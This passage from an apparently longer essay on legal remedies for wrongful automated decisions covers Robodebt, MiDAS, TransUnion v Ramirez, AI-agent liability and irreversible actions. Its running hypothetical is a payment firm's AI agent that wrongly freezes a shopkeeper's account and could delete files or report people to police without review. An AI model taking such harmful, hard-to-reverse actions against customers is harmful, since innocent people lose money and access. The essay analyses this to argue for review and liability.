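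Later awards have also been small. Tehran Bureau's *Fulmen v Council of the European Union* reports that Fulmen's owner, Fereydoun Mahmoudian, received €71,000 in 2019 after more than three years on the list, which is less than €65 a day. Judges often refuse interim relief because damages can make up for financial loss later, but these awards covered harm such as damage to reputation rather than lost business. A company that cannot prove which contracts it lost because of the listing may get neither interim relief nor compensation for those losses.

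### The Robodebt and MiDAS settlements

Australia's government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people under Robodebt, a scheme that averaged annual income to claim welfare debts. It refunded or cancelled debts and paid a further A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was.

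The Australian government settled again over Robodebt, and on 23 June 2026 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved another A$475 million in compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment.

| Claimant's position | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| The government collected money for a debt based wholly on averaging, or collected more than a later recalculation supported | A$1,750, without evidence |
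| The government claimed an averaged debt but collected nothing, or collected no more than the recalculated debt | A$1,000, with evidence of loss |
| The debt came from income details the person supplied after a Robodebt letter | None, and no individual assessment |
| A debt contributed to the death of someone close to the claimant, who became mentally ill as a result | None, but can seek an individual assessment |

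People who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, among other sums, but the last payments may not arrive until July 2028. Offering a choice is sensible because someone with a small loss can instead take A$1,750 without searching for ten-year-old records.

The scheme pays only people who registered. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 did. That is fewer than three in ten of the roughly 433,000 people against whom the government had claimed unlawful debts. The government's records show who belongs in each category, so it could have offered the A$1,750 payments without waiting for people to come forward. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

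Michigan's settlement over MiDAS, a system that automatically accused people of benefit fraud, paid generously but covered a much smaller share of those affected. About 3,000 people split $20 million and got back more than the agency had wrongly taken from them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected (MIRS, 2024, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*). But state law gave claimants only six months to act, and in 2019 Michigan's highest court excluded anyone from whom the agency had first collected money before 9 March 2015. Six months is very short when an agency sends its notices to online accounts that people have stopped using.

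### Who may sue over a false mark

TransUnion, a credit bureau, wrongly matched the 8,185 people in Sergio Ramirez's lawsuit to a US Treasury list, and a jury awarded each of them about $7,300. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court limited the main claim to people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses, because the majority held that a risk of future harm was not enough to sue for damages in federal court.

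Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the court's three liberals. He argued that, historically, a person could sue over a violation of her own legal rights without proving further harm. He also pointed out that state courts do not have to follow the federal limit, so some of the people the ruling excluded might still sue there.

The majority's rule gives a company little financial reason to check a mark until it sends the mark to someone. That fits AI agents poorly, because a company's own agent can act on a mark without the company sending it to anyone. The shopkeeper could probably sue over the freeze because it cost her money, but a customer whose mark only makes the agent more likely to freeze her next month probably could not.

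### Changing the system that erred

Compensation does not ensure that an agency will improve. Michigan's agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, but a few years later it was demanding that people repay pandemic benefits before it had resolved their appeals. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the agency's director said in January 2024 that a replacement computer system should be fully functional in 2025. The agency was still developing the system in May 2025.

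A useful order to change a system specifies the change, sets a deadline and appoints someone outside the agency to check that the change is made. The promise not to collect during appeals is a good example of a specific change because a claimant can tell at once if the agency breaks it.

Group re-review would find the other customers whom the payment firm has already misjudged. To protect future customers, the firm could test every new version of the agent on the shopkeeper's case. It should add variations with other names and nationalities, because a careless engineer could get the agent to pass the original test by telling it to ignore this one wholesaler.

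### Who pays when one firm's agent acts for another

The payment firm may rent its agent from a vendor that built it on a third company's model. Each of the three can blame the others, and the shopkeeper has a contract with only one of them.

In the Robodebt case, which concerned human officials, Justice Beach thought the government could have been liable either as the officials' employer or because their conduct counted as its own. The second argument suits an AI agent better, since software is not an employee. But the claim also required that the officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. That is hard to prove about a program, so a similar claim over an AI agent would have to concern what the people who deployed it knew when they left it running.

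Since January 2026, California law has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle how any compensation should be divided among them. Developers can also face claims from people who are not their customers. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies, go forward as a nationwide collective action. She had earlier accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

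European law would help the shopkeeper less. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was dropping a proposed directive on AI liability. The EU's new product-liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a shop's missed sales.

The simplest arrangement would make the firm that used the agent pay the harmed person in full, and let that firm recover money from the agent's builder. A customer whose account is frozen knows which firm froze it, and that firm chose the agent and profited from it. The builder should still bear part of the cost when the same defect affects several firms' customers, because it is best placed to notice the pattern and fix the defect. Builders' contracts often cap what they owe, so the law may need to stop them from passing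 the whole cost to a small client.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company disabled his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022 that the investigator had been unable to reach him because he had lost his phone number and email address along with the account.

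Google could have restored the account, but it could not have undone the investigation. So the harder an action is to reverse, the less freedom an agent should have to take it before review.

| Action | What reversal leaves unrepaired | What the agent could do before review |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | Usually little, if the hold is short | Act at once |
| Freeze an account | Missed rent and lost sales | Act at once, leave money for living costs and alert an employee |
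| Delete a user's files | Everything, unless there is a backup | Block access and keep the files |
| Send a mark to other firms | Copies that nobody can trace, and decisions based on them | Keep the mark inside the firm |
| Report someone to the police | Whatever the police have already done | Draft the report for an employee to send |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* also argues that a human check is too late if it comes after a payment, a message or a change to a record. A firm can sometimes make such an action reversible by delaying it. If outgoing reports wait in a queue for an hour, an employee can still stop a false one.

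Some reports cannot wait even that long, for instance when a child seems to be in immediate danger. The agent itself might then send the report, as long as it labels the report as unchecked by a person and an employee reviews it straight away. These emergencies should be rare enough for a firm to have enough staff to review them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made about 11 child-safety reports a day based on a classifier's judgement, so one employee could check them all.

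### Would liability make enforcers too timid?

A firm that has to pay for every mistaken freeze may let terrorist financiers through. EU judges use a similar argument to justify awarding damages only for serious breaches. They reason that an institution that fears paying for ordinary errors might not use its powers fully. American law goes further for banks by protecting them from lawsuits over the suspicious-activity reports they file.

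How timid a firm becomes depends on the amounts. Suppose it expects to lose *F* if it lets a sanctioned person's money go, and *C* if it freezes an innocent customer's account. Its cheapest policy is to freeze whenever the chance of guilt is above

*C* ÷ (*C* + *F*).

Suppose *F* is £100,000. If a wrongful freeze costs the firm only £20, it will freeze an account when the chance of guilt is about 1 in 5,000. If a wrongful freeze costs £2,000, the chance must be about 2%. A flag with a 1% chance of being right would then no longer justify a freeze, and the firm would have reason to look at a passport first. If a wrongful freeze costs £100,000, the firm would leave alone anyone more likely innocent than guilty, which is the timidity critics fear.

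The shopkeeper's firm is much closer to the £20 case, so moderate liability would correct its incentives more than distort them. Liability could also be low for the first day of a freeze, when speed matters most, and higher for each day after that.

Even a careful firm will sometimes freeze an innocent person's account, and that person loses the same amount whether or not anyone was careless. American vaccine law handles a similar problem with a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault and draws its money from a small tax on each dose. Congress created it in the 1980s after lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market. If a payment network with 10 million customers wrongly froze 10,000 of their accounts, it could pay each affected person £500 at a cost of 50p per customer across the network. The charge should rise with a firm's error rate, so that careful firms don't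 pay for other firms' mistakes.
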